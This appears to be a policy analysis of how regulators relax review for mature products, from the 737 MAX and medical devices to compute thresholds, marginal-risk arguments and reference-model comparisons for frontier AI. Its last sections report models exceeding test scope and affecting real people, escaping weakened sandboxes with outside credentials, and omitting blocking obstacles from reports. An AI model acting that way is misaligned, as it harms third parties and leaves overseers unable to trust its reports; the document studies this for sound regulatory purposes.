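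A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). In both, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the 737 MAX's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product process. The process worked for separate changes, but it did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects or with how new systems interacted with old ones and with the pilots.

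The 737 MAX used the same angle sensors as the previous 737, and none of the changes affected how they worked. The review covered only changes and the parts they affected, so it left out the sensors. But MCAS depended on the sensors, so a false reading could now move the tail. The experts recommended that reviewers also look at parts that *affect* a change.

Medical devices can have the same problem. A hospital's scanner might occasionally label an image with the wrong side of the body, which a radiologist would usually notice. If the hospital adds a program that uses the label to direct treatment, the fault becomes more dangerous even though the scanner has not changed.

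An aircraft design needs a new certificate if a change to it is "substantial", but FAA guidance on this term focused on large structural changes and did not treat new software, or a new role for the pilots, as substantial. MCAS was a physically small addition to the aircraft, yet it used the tail in a way that the regulations had not anticipated.

Boeing also changed MCAS during certification. It had designed the system for certain high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not update all the safety documents to match. The documents also relied on pilots responding to a fault within about four seconds. MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees a second, so the surface would have moved only about 1.1 degrees in that time. A NASA study had found that airline pilots could take substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events.

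Boeing and the FAA applied the rule less strictly than intended. Reviewers were supposed to assume that a change affected the whole aircraft unless the manufacturer showed otherwise. Boeing instead presented each change separately and showed that it met the relevant regulation. The experts wanted the FAA to return to the original approach. They also wanted criteria, which the FAA lacked, for recognising when a design is too old to support modern safety features.

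The changed-product rule was only part of the failure. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, some of whom reportedly faced undue pressure, and different groups of officials received information about MCAS in fragments. The experts believed the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded further analysis if they had fully understood MCAS. A completely new certificate might not have prevented the crashes if the FAA had still known as little about the software.

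In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which adopted several of these ideas. The Act required the FAA to revise the process so that reviewers evaluate changes in the context of the whole aircraft, and to define the rule's key terms. The FAA also had to consider whether to set an age beyond which manufacturers can no longer amend a certificate. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical details of systems like MCAS.

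The Act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying airliners without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The MAX met only part of the latest standard for these systems, and two versions were still awaiting certification as the deadline approached. Congress exempted them in December 2022, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the MAX. Boeing had argued that pilots would be safer if all versions of the MAX had similar cockpits. This argument is reasonable, but it can also justify keeping an outdated design indefinitely, because every new version will follow older ones that pilots already know.

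### Novelty, record of use and size of change

The three fields differ in what officials look for and in the dangers they are most likely to miss.

| Field | What makes review lighter | What can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy after 2016 | The vector, genes, delivery method and safety tests are familiar | A familiar method that is still dangerous |
| European implants | The device has a long record and a simple, stable design | Harm that nobody recorded |
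| Modified aircraft | The change is small, or does not affect the part in question | An old part that becomes dangerous because of a new one |

Suppose a company replaces the hand-designed rules in its mammogram software with a neural network, but keeps the same screen layout and labelling. If a regulator used novelty as its test, the first company to do this would get a full review and the tenth probably would not, even though the tenth company's network could be worse and its developers might have made different mistakes.

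Neither company would qualify for lighter review under the European criteria, because mammogram software has a long record but not a stable design. The European criteria are the safest of the three tests, but they would deny lighter review even to a very good product for as long as the field keeps changing.

Under the aircraft test, the change would count as small if the regulator compared the screen and labelling, and large if it compared the code. Neither comparison would show whether radiologists read mammograms differently, which matters most to patients. If the new program is right more often, radiologists may start to trust it and check unmarked areas less carefully. To find out, the regulator would have to test the radiologist and the software together, just as the FAA's reviewers should have examined MCAS together with the sensors and the pilots.

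## Where the line between frontier and mature AI models is drawn

Mammogram software is a single type of product, so the FDA could move all of it to a lower class in one decision. General-purpose AI models have no comparable types. Lawmakers instead draw a line between frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability at the time, and all others. The models below the line include some that were never advanced and some that are mature, meaning that rivals have matched their capabilities and people have used them widely for long enough to know more about their risks. A mature model can still be dangerous, so it matters what the line measures.

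### Fixed, relative and hazard-based lines

The simplest line is a fixed threshold, usually for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before they start, so they know in advance whether the rules will apply. But a model's training compute never falls, so a model above the threshold stays there, however old and outclassed it becomes, unless someone raises the threshold. A developer who learns to build an equally capable model with less compute can also keep the new one below the threshold and avoid review.

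A relative line compares each model with the best one available. A model leaves review when enough better ones appear, even if nobody has learned more about its risks. How long that takes depends on the pace of the field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that the score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Suppose a rule released any model that had fallen 10 points behind the best. If the best score rose by 8 points a year, a leading model would leave review after 15 months. At 15 points a year, it would leave after 8 months, and regulators would have about half as much experience of its use.

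A hazard-based line depends on whether a model can give specified kinds of dangerous help, such as talking an amateur through the production of a pathogen. A model leaves review if tests show that it can't give that help, or if defences improve enough that the help no longer matters much. For example, a model's skill at finding software flaws is of little use to an attacker once software companies have fixed every flaw it can find in their products. This line comes closest to what regulators worry about, but it is the hardest to apply because testers can miss abilities that users later bring out with extra training or better tools.

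A hypothetical model released in early 2025 took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, was among the best at the time and could give real help with cyberattacks. By the end of 2026, many models are better. A fixed line at 10^25 operations still covers it, though one at 10^26 never did. A line set relative to other models probably no longer covers it. A hazard-based line covers it until defenders have caught up with what it can do.

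### The European definition and its exits

The EU's AI Act uses both a relative line and a fixed one. It places extra duties, such as adversarial testing and incident reporting, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are mainly those with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is only presumed to have them.

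Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can contest the classification by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification.

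If the Commission has instead designated a model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give new, objective and detailed reasons.

Neither route fits a model that has only aged. A developer makes its rebuttal when it notifies the Commission, which may be before training has finished and before anyone has used the model. Developers can request reassessment later, but Article 52 gives this right only to those whose models the Commission has designated, not to those whose models crossed the 10^25 compute threshold. The developer of a three-year-old model above that threshold therefore has no express right to a reassessment, though it could still write to the Commission, which has to keep its list of these models up to date.

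The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. If the largest training runs keep growing, the Commission should raise it to cover only the most advanced models. But if the aim is to keep covering models that can do a particular kind of damage, the Commission should lower it, because training those models takes less compute over time.

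The criteria for designation also include how widely people use a model. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. An older model could therefore enter the class by becoming popular, even if it is no longer among the best. The rule for new medicines is nearly the opposite, since five years on the market can be enough to end the extra monitoring.

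The duty to report serious incidents to the Commission also ends when a model leaves the class, so a regulator that removed a model by mistake would have little chance of noticing. Even for models still in the class, the duty may be limited. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it covered a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but may not cover future ones.

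### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 sets a fixed compute threshold ten times higher than Europe's. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The heavier duties also depend on the $500 million revenue test, so a company's duties for its models can change when its revenue does.

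By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update these definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour defining models by training compute rather than by a judgement about capability, although outsiders have found even compute hard to estimate. The department only makes recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the definitions.

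The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. In November 2026 a state report recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If California adopted such standards, a model that fell below the frontier line would still be subject to oversight, much as a reclassified device still has to meet the controls of its new class.

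AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely adopts California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its revenue test. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule fills an obvious gap, because distillation is a fairly direct way to move capabilities from a model above a compute threshold to one below it.

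CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these laws with the EU's code of practice. It finds that they have converged on methods such as incident reporting but still differ on what to govern, including how large a model must be to be covered.

### Federal proposals and an abandoned export rule

Congress has three frontier AI proposals pending. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would set requirements that vary with the size of the developer and focus on the largest companies and the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's later version, like the other two proposals, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI.

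The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Because this kind of licence applies to new releases, the definition of "advanced" would matter most for developers just behind the leaders. If the definition rose as the leading models improved, a company could avoid the licence by releasing its model a year later.

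The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to a hazard-based line. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals, but note that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Any number Congress wrote into such a law could be badly out of date before anyone applied it.

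The clearest attempt at a relative line in US rules was an export control the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It restricted exports of the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The reasoning was that stopping a foreign company from obtaining a model makes little sense when the company can freely download a better one.

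Under that rule, the line would have moved automatically each time someone published a stronger model. This would have kept the line up to date, but a single company, possibly a foreign one, could have ended controls on many closed models by publishing its own model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before most of it was due to take effect.

### Why training compute drifts

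A compute threshold rests on the idea that more computation means more capability. This is roughly true at any one time, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that this efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If a capability takes *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* years it takes about:

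*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 6^*t*

It takes a tenth as much when 6^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months.

| Time since the capability took 10^26 operations | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 15 months | about 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. On this estimate, by January 2027, when the first review of the law's definitions is due, developers will need only about a tenth as much computation to match a model that was exactly at the law's threshold on the day of signing. To keep covering the same capability, the state would have to lower the threshold to about 10^25 operations by then and divide it by six every year after that.

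The estimate is uncertain, and the timing depends heavily on it. The tenfold fall would take 25 months if efficiency rose threefold a year, but 12 months if it rose tenfold a year.

Another complication is that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In one of Davidson's invented examples, a change in a model's design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer with a small budget would then gain much less than the average figure suggests. This matters most for the bottom row of the table, which extends the trend down to runs a couple of hundred times smaller. The 15-month figure is probably less affected, because the step from 10^26 to 10^25 is short.

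Even a slower drift would be a problem for a fixed compute threshold. The FDA could decide when to lower the level of review for mammogram software. Under the threshold, the level of review for a given capability falls a little every month without any such decision, because new models reach that capability with less compute.

### A dispute about 10^25

In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began circulating in Congress. It classified models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

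Sacks returned to the subject on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models take roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed cutoff, so the bill would impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. The concern about incentives is fair, since Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can.

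The figure of 10^27 looks much weaker in light of *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published four days later. It reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. For those models, the proposed cutoff is less than ten times below the frontier.

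Readers on the forum LessWrong quickly saw the difficulty for rules based on compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that an Anthropic researcher had confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the models did not get most of their abilities from uncounted computation. backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One commenter replies that the statement covers only most of the models, so the very strongest could have used more. The commenter also argues that the damage to such agreements depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need.

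Under California's SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The law's duties for each new frontier model would therefore not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, and California would have lightened review for some of the world's most capable models without deciding to. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained at least one model above the threshold, and developers can voluntarily publish safety information about smaller models.

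Europe's lower threshold leaves a wider margin, though perhaps not for long. If a current frontier model took 5 × 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with 10^25 after about 11 months at the sixfold rate. By then the frontier would presumably have advanced, so the EU's presumption would still cover the new leaders, but it would start to miss models as capable as the leaders of 2026.

A developer can easily apply a compute threshold to its own models, but outsiders would struggle to check the result because they largely depend on the developer's calculations. If the public estimates were too high, a regulator that relied on them would have misclassified some models.

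### Measuring capability directly

The obvious remedy is to measure what models can do, and Kaplan's article is mainly about a measurement that comes closer to that: pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to compress text during the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Laboratories would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

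Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when developers use more computation, so a limit based on it would not drift the way a compute threshold does. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and act as assistants. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can help someone do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

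Tests of particular abilities also have problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If several models solve nearly every task in a test, the scores no longer show which is best, and drawing a relative line becomes guesswork. For a hazard-based line, a hard test that a model fails can give some reassurance, but testers first have to build one that is hard enough and resembles the real danger.

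These difficulties are a reason to keep compute as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group convened by California's governor, takes roughly this view. It considers training compute the most attractive cost-based threshold but recommends combining it with other measures. Under this approach, developers have to test their models if they exceed the compute threshold, and what happens next depends on the results. The filter works only if lawmakers set the threshold well below the compute needed for the capability that worries them and lower it as efficiency improves.

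Anthropic's draft bill combined a compute line with a harm threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under a confidential draft obtained by Politico, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A small company that crossed the compute line would therefore face the testing and reporting rules but would be unlikely to have a harmless model blocked. That answers part of Sacks's objection. The company would still have to pay for the tests, and somebody would have to predict how many people a model might hurt, which is much harder than counting operations.

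### The marginal-risk case for releasing older models

The best argument for treating mature models more lightly is that they add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing products already pose. Suppose anyone can download a model that explains how to exploit a common flaw in web servers. If another company releases a model with the same ability, an attacker gains very little. Months of special review would delay ordinary users' access to the new model and protect almost nobody.

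In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined research on how people might misuse open models, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. They found that much of it did not compare the models with existing tools, such as web search. A model that gives dangerous instructions may add no risk if the same instructions are in a library book. They proposed that anyone assessing a threat should first work out the existing risk and defences, then ask what the model changes.

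Developers have applied similar reasoning to themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The argument that a new model adds little risk because existing models are just as capable can hold only for a specific ability and a specific group of users. A new model may match an old one at finding software flaws but be much better at writing convincing messages to the people who run the software. Its marginal risk is then small for finding flaws but possibly large for the two abilities combined. A general claim that a model is "no better than what is out there" tends to obscure this difference.

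### More harm without new abilities

The main objection is that harm depends on how many people use an ability as well as on whether it exists. Suppose an attack with an existing model costs $1,000 in computing and access fees, and criminals carry out 100 such attacks a year. A new model with the same skills cuts the cost to $10, and the number of attacks rises to 1,000 a year. Nobody can do anything that was impossible before, yet there are ten times as many victims. An assessor who checked only for new abilities, rather than estimating the change in total harm, would have found no marginal risk.

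Better tools can also raise a model's risk long after its release, even if the model has not changed. A model that was fairly harmless in a chat window can do more when software lets it take hundreds of steps on its own.

Supporters of lighter review can reasonably reply that, if ordinary security precautions would stop most such attacks, spending money on those precautions would do more good than restricting familiar models. But some organisations will not take them, and a regulator has to consider the defences people actually have. A hazard-based line would therefore keep such a model under review for longer than the defences of the best-protected companies alone would suggest.

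Another objection is that small increases in risk compound when many developers use the argument. Suppose regulators accept any release that raises total risk by no more than 5% over its current level. After ten releases, the risk can reach 1.05^10, or about 1.63 times its starting level. This is predicate creep, with each release compared to the whole market instead of a single predicate. Marginal-risk reasoning can even reward carelessness, because once one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, every later release of a similar model looks harmless.

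Defenders of this approach can answer that the first release has already done the damage, and that restricting the tenth developer will not undo it. This is right if the first model is freely available and the later ones are no cheaper, better known or easier to use, but not if the authorities could still withdraw the first model or if most attackers have not used it.

SB 53 sensibly limits the argument that a model adds little risk if its information is already available elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information a model provides only if the public can get it in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. This sets the baseline at what people could do without foundation models, so it does not rise with each release.

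How people get access to a model also affects how much its age should count toward lighter review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of experts, warns that developers cannot recall a released open-weight model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring them. If a mature model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and cut off access, so a mistaken decision to lighten review is partly reversible. If the developer then publishes the weights, the model's abilities stay the same and may be well behind the frontier, but a long record of safe use on the developer's own service is weak evidence of how other people will use a copy.

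## Clearing a new AI model by comparison with an assessed one

A developer can sometimes skip part of the review for a frontier model by showing that it is no riskier than a model already assessed. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter makes allowances for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories face less paperwork than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

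### The European reference model

The comparison covers one risk at a time. The Code names four risks that every developer must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A new model might therefore count as similar for weapons but not for cyberattacks.

An earlier model can serve as the reference if:

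1. it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has received the report; or it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025;
2. the developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards;
3. nothing else gives good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code presumes that developers know enough about their own models, and about any other model for which they have everything a full assessment would need, including the weights. A rival's closed model would therefore rarely qualify.

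The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially raise the risk, and there is no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

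The Code requires "light-weight" benchmarks that are at least state of the art, but doesn't name them. The developer must make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do. It may disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk, but must leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

The biggest exemption is from independent external evaluation. Developers normally have to let qualified outsiders test a model for each risk, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If a model is similar to an assessed one for a given risk, it needs no outside evaluators for that risk, and after release the developer doesn't have to give them free access to keep studying it. The developer can also skip the public summary of its risk report. If the model is similar for every risk identified,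 the developer also doesn't have to make the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a company's most capable models.

The developer must still assess the new model, monitor its use and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. The provision therefore reduces outside scrutiny more than testing, which leaves the AI Office as almost the only body that could spot a bad comparison.

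The Code separately exempts developers from its security rules, which protect against theft, for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The abandoned US export rule had a similar exemption.

### The Code and the device test

Instead of a device's intended use, the Code compares the ways in which each model could cause harm.

| Feature | US device test | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
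| Comparator | A lawfully marketed device, from any manufacturer | An assessed or pre-Code model, usually the developer's own |
| Old products | Many types sold before May 1976 qualify | Models sold before July 2025 can qualify |
| Scope | The whole device, for one intended use | One risk at a time |
| Standard | At least as safe and effective | No materially greater risk, and no higher scores on relevant benchmarks |
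| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |
| Comparator later proves unsafe | The clearance stands unless the FDA acts | The developer has six months to respond |

A company testing a cancer-detection program wants it to find as many cancers as possible, whereas a developer that wants to skip outside evaluation needs its model to do no better than the reference at, say, planning a cyberattack. Weak testing makes that easier, because a model given poor tools or too little time will get a low score.

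Accepting every model from before July 2025 resembles the decision to accept medical devices from before 1976, but it probably matters less. A new model that can do no more than one from mid-2025 is well behind the frontier, and fewer new models will qualify under the clause each year.

Whether small differences can build up over successive comparisons, as they do in predicate creep, depends partly on whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can be a reference. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, which normally includes outside evaluation. If skipping it disqualifies a model, every comparison has to go back to a fully assessed or pre-Code model, and no chain can form. But a developer could argue that its model qualifies because it completed everything the Code required of it. The Code elsewhere refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment,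 which slightly favours the stricter reading.

Under the looser reading, small gains could add up quickly. Suppose each release scores one point higher on a test of hacking skill, and the developer disregards the gain as minor. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in June, September and November 2026, about 11 weeks apart. At that pace, a chain of comparisons would reach its fifth in about a year, compared with 11 years in the medical device example. Those models improved too much to count as similar, but minor updates can come just as often.

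The developer must also judge each model against capability tiers it defined in advance, which is the main safeguard against drift. A tier works like a special control with a pass mark, except that the developer writes the tier and can revise it.

If a reference model loses its status, the Code also requires the developer to find another reference or complete the skipped work within six months. This is stricter than the device rules, but six months is a long time in AI. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed an incident that occurred during its cyber testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations.

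If a reference model lost its status over such an incident, a developer relying on it would have had until early February 2027. Anthropic released three more models in just over three months. However, a serious incident with a similar model can require a developer to update its risk report sooner.

### How developers decide that a model is close enough

Early versions of developers' own frameworks set numerical thresholds for when a new model needed its own assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last assessed one, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute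 and after every three months of fine-tuning.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year. At that rate, better algorithms alone would raise effective compute fourfold in about nine months (ln 4 / ln 6 ≈ 0.77 years), so Anthropic's six-month limit would have come first unless the company also used more computation.

Later rules relied more on judgement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version called for a further assessment if an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered incremental updates and distilled models if they brought unexpectedly large gains. A company can't know whether a gain is unexpectedly large without some testing, so rules like these still need a quick check of every model. METR (2025) provides a framework template that developers can adapt, with a separate section for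 similarly safe models.

By autumn 2026 Anthropic was using comparison mainly to interpret test results rather than to avoid running tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model, covers many tests. On biological and chemical weapons, it reports that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept that model below Anthropic's higher danger threshold. Anthropic therefore also placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold and kept the same biological safeguards. It carried over its August judgement that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, was low.

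Because Anthropic had run the full set of tests, it could also see where Opus 5.5 differed. When the model worked as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

One of the broader arguments in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This again relies on the developer's track record, with the added difficulty that Anthropic might have missed any hidden misalignment in the earlier models. Anthropic offers other evidence, including its own alignment tests, and lists sudden changes as models scale up among the limitations.

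The baseline can also get worse. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A later model could then be "no riskier than the last one" and still exceed the "very low" risk that Anthropic had estimated a few months before.

Outside evaluators also rely on earlier models. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but judged that the model was roughly on trend. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It added a few tests of its own over 10 business days, half the period the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

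Knowing that a new model is "on trend" gives limited reassurance when the trend is towards more dangerous abilities. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", though it thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic finds each model moderately more capable than the last and then decides by feel whether it has crossed a threshold. In one exercise, experts used Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released only seven weeks earlier. None of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agrees that the model belongs below the higher weapons threshold. But he wants Anthropic to specify what number would have put it above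 that threshold. Without such a number, a series of modest increases in capability could pass the danger point before anyone notices.

### Choosing the comparator for Claude Mythos 5.2

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

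Mythos 5.2 breaks out about as often as Opus 5.5 and 92% less often than Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026) put the improvement over Mythos 5 in the headline of *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, which is fair for readers who want to know how the Mythos line has changed since June. But that improvement is a poor basis for lighter review, because a model that broke out in 20% of scenarios would also look much safer than Mythos 5, even though its rate would be six times that of Opus 5.5.

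A regulator should therefore prefer to compare the new model with the safest recent model of similar ability, here Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 is a doubtful comparator anyway, because the incident at AISI might be good reason to think its risks were unacceptable.

The difference of 0.2 percentage points between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also needs a margin of error. If Anthropic had used 1,000 scenarios for each model, the 95% margin would be about 1.5 points either way, so Mythos 5.2 could be somewhat safer or somewhat less safe than Opus 5.5.

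The models also differ more in ability than in how often they leave their sandboxes. Anthropic tested whether the models could rediscover 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. The difference of about 150 vulnerabilities is well beyond sampling error, so Mythos 5.2 would probably not count as similar to Opus 5.5 for cyberattacks under the Code. A model that leaves its sandbox just as often but is better at hacking can do more damage each time.

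Even this benchmark may understate the change, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. A Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery results when both scanned Firefox. Opus 5.5 had done at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Anthropic's Opus 5.5 report, so one would expect a similar gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at finding vulnerabilities.

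The comparison also depends on which version of a model is under review. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Under the Code, each comparison covers a single version, so Fable 5.2 could qualify even if Mythos 5.2 did not. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. A reviewer would have to check this by attacking both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, because the drop could mean that the safeguards block fewer harmless requests or that they miss more dangerous ones.

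### GPT-6.2 and the limits of "about the same"

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

A general verdict of "about the same" would hide that change. An agent that doesn't mention a missing file may give its user an incomplete report that looks complete. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, but customers who use the model in other software may not have those instructions.

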